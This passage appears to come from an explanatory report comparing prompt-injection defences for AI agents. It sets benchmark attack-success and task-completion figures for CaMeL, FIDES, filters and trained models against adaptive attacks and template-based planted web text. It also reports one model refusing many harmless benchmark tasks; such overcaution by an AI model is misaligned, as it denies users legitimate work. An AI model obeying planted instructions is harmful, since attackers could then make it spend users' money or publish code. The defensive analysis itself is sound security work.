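| CaMeL, GPT-4o | 0% | 54% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues, from published results |
| CaMeL, adapted version | 0% | 30% | *SecureClaw* |
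| FIDES with policy checks, GPT-4o | 0%, after manual review | About 50% | Costa and colleagues |

The rows come from different set-ups, so small differences mean little. Other simple methods did worse in Bhagwatkar's test. A program that detected attacks still let 8% through and cut the share of tasks completed to 41%. Marking untrusted text so that the model could recognise it still let 42% of attacks succeed.

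Training has also improved. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5, and never with GPT-5.5. For a developer using GPT-5.5, CaMeL would have added no measurable protection against these attacks and would have left more tasks unfinished.

The reply is that benchmarks contain fixed attacks, while a determined attacker keeps trying. Bhagwatkar and colleagues concede much of this. They call the attacks in existing benchmarks weak, and they designed stronger ones that adapt to the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise warn against treating GPT-5.5's perfect score as evidence of general resistance. Claude Fable 5 refused many of the benchmark's harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks, so it may behave differently on a real page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr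 and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Willison argues that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises developers to assume an attacker could make an agent do anything its user could.

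Willison's argument applies most strongly to an attacker who can test an attack repeatedly before using it and needs only one valuable success. Much of the text planted on the open web is different, because its authors seldom revise it and most of it follows a few dozen templates. Khodayari and colleagues recommend defending against those templates first. A filter that blocked them would remove most known planted text with little effort, but not the subtler text that phrase searches miss.

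A well-trained model and a filter therefore seem the better choice for an agent that only writes reports, especially since FIDES would let a misleading summary through anyway. If an agent can spend money or publish code, a limit that holds even when the model is fooled is worth having, even though it leaves some tasks unfinished.

Developers can combine the two approaches by filtering out suspicious text before a label-tracking system reads it, which adds protection. Costa and colleagues also mention using a filter to upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted, which would let the agent finish more tasks. They warn that this could weaken the guarantee, because any attack the filter missed would then carry a trusted label.
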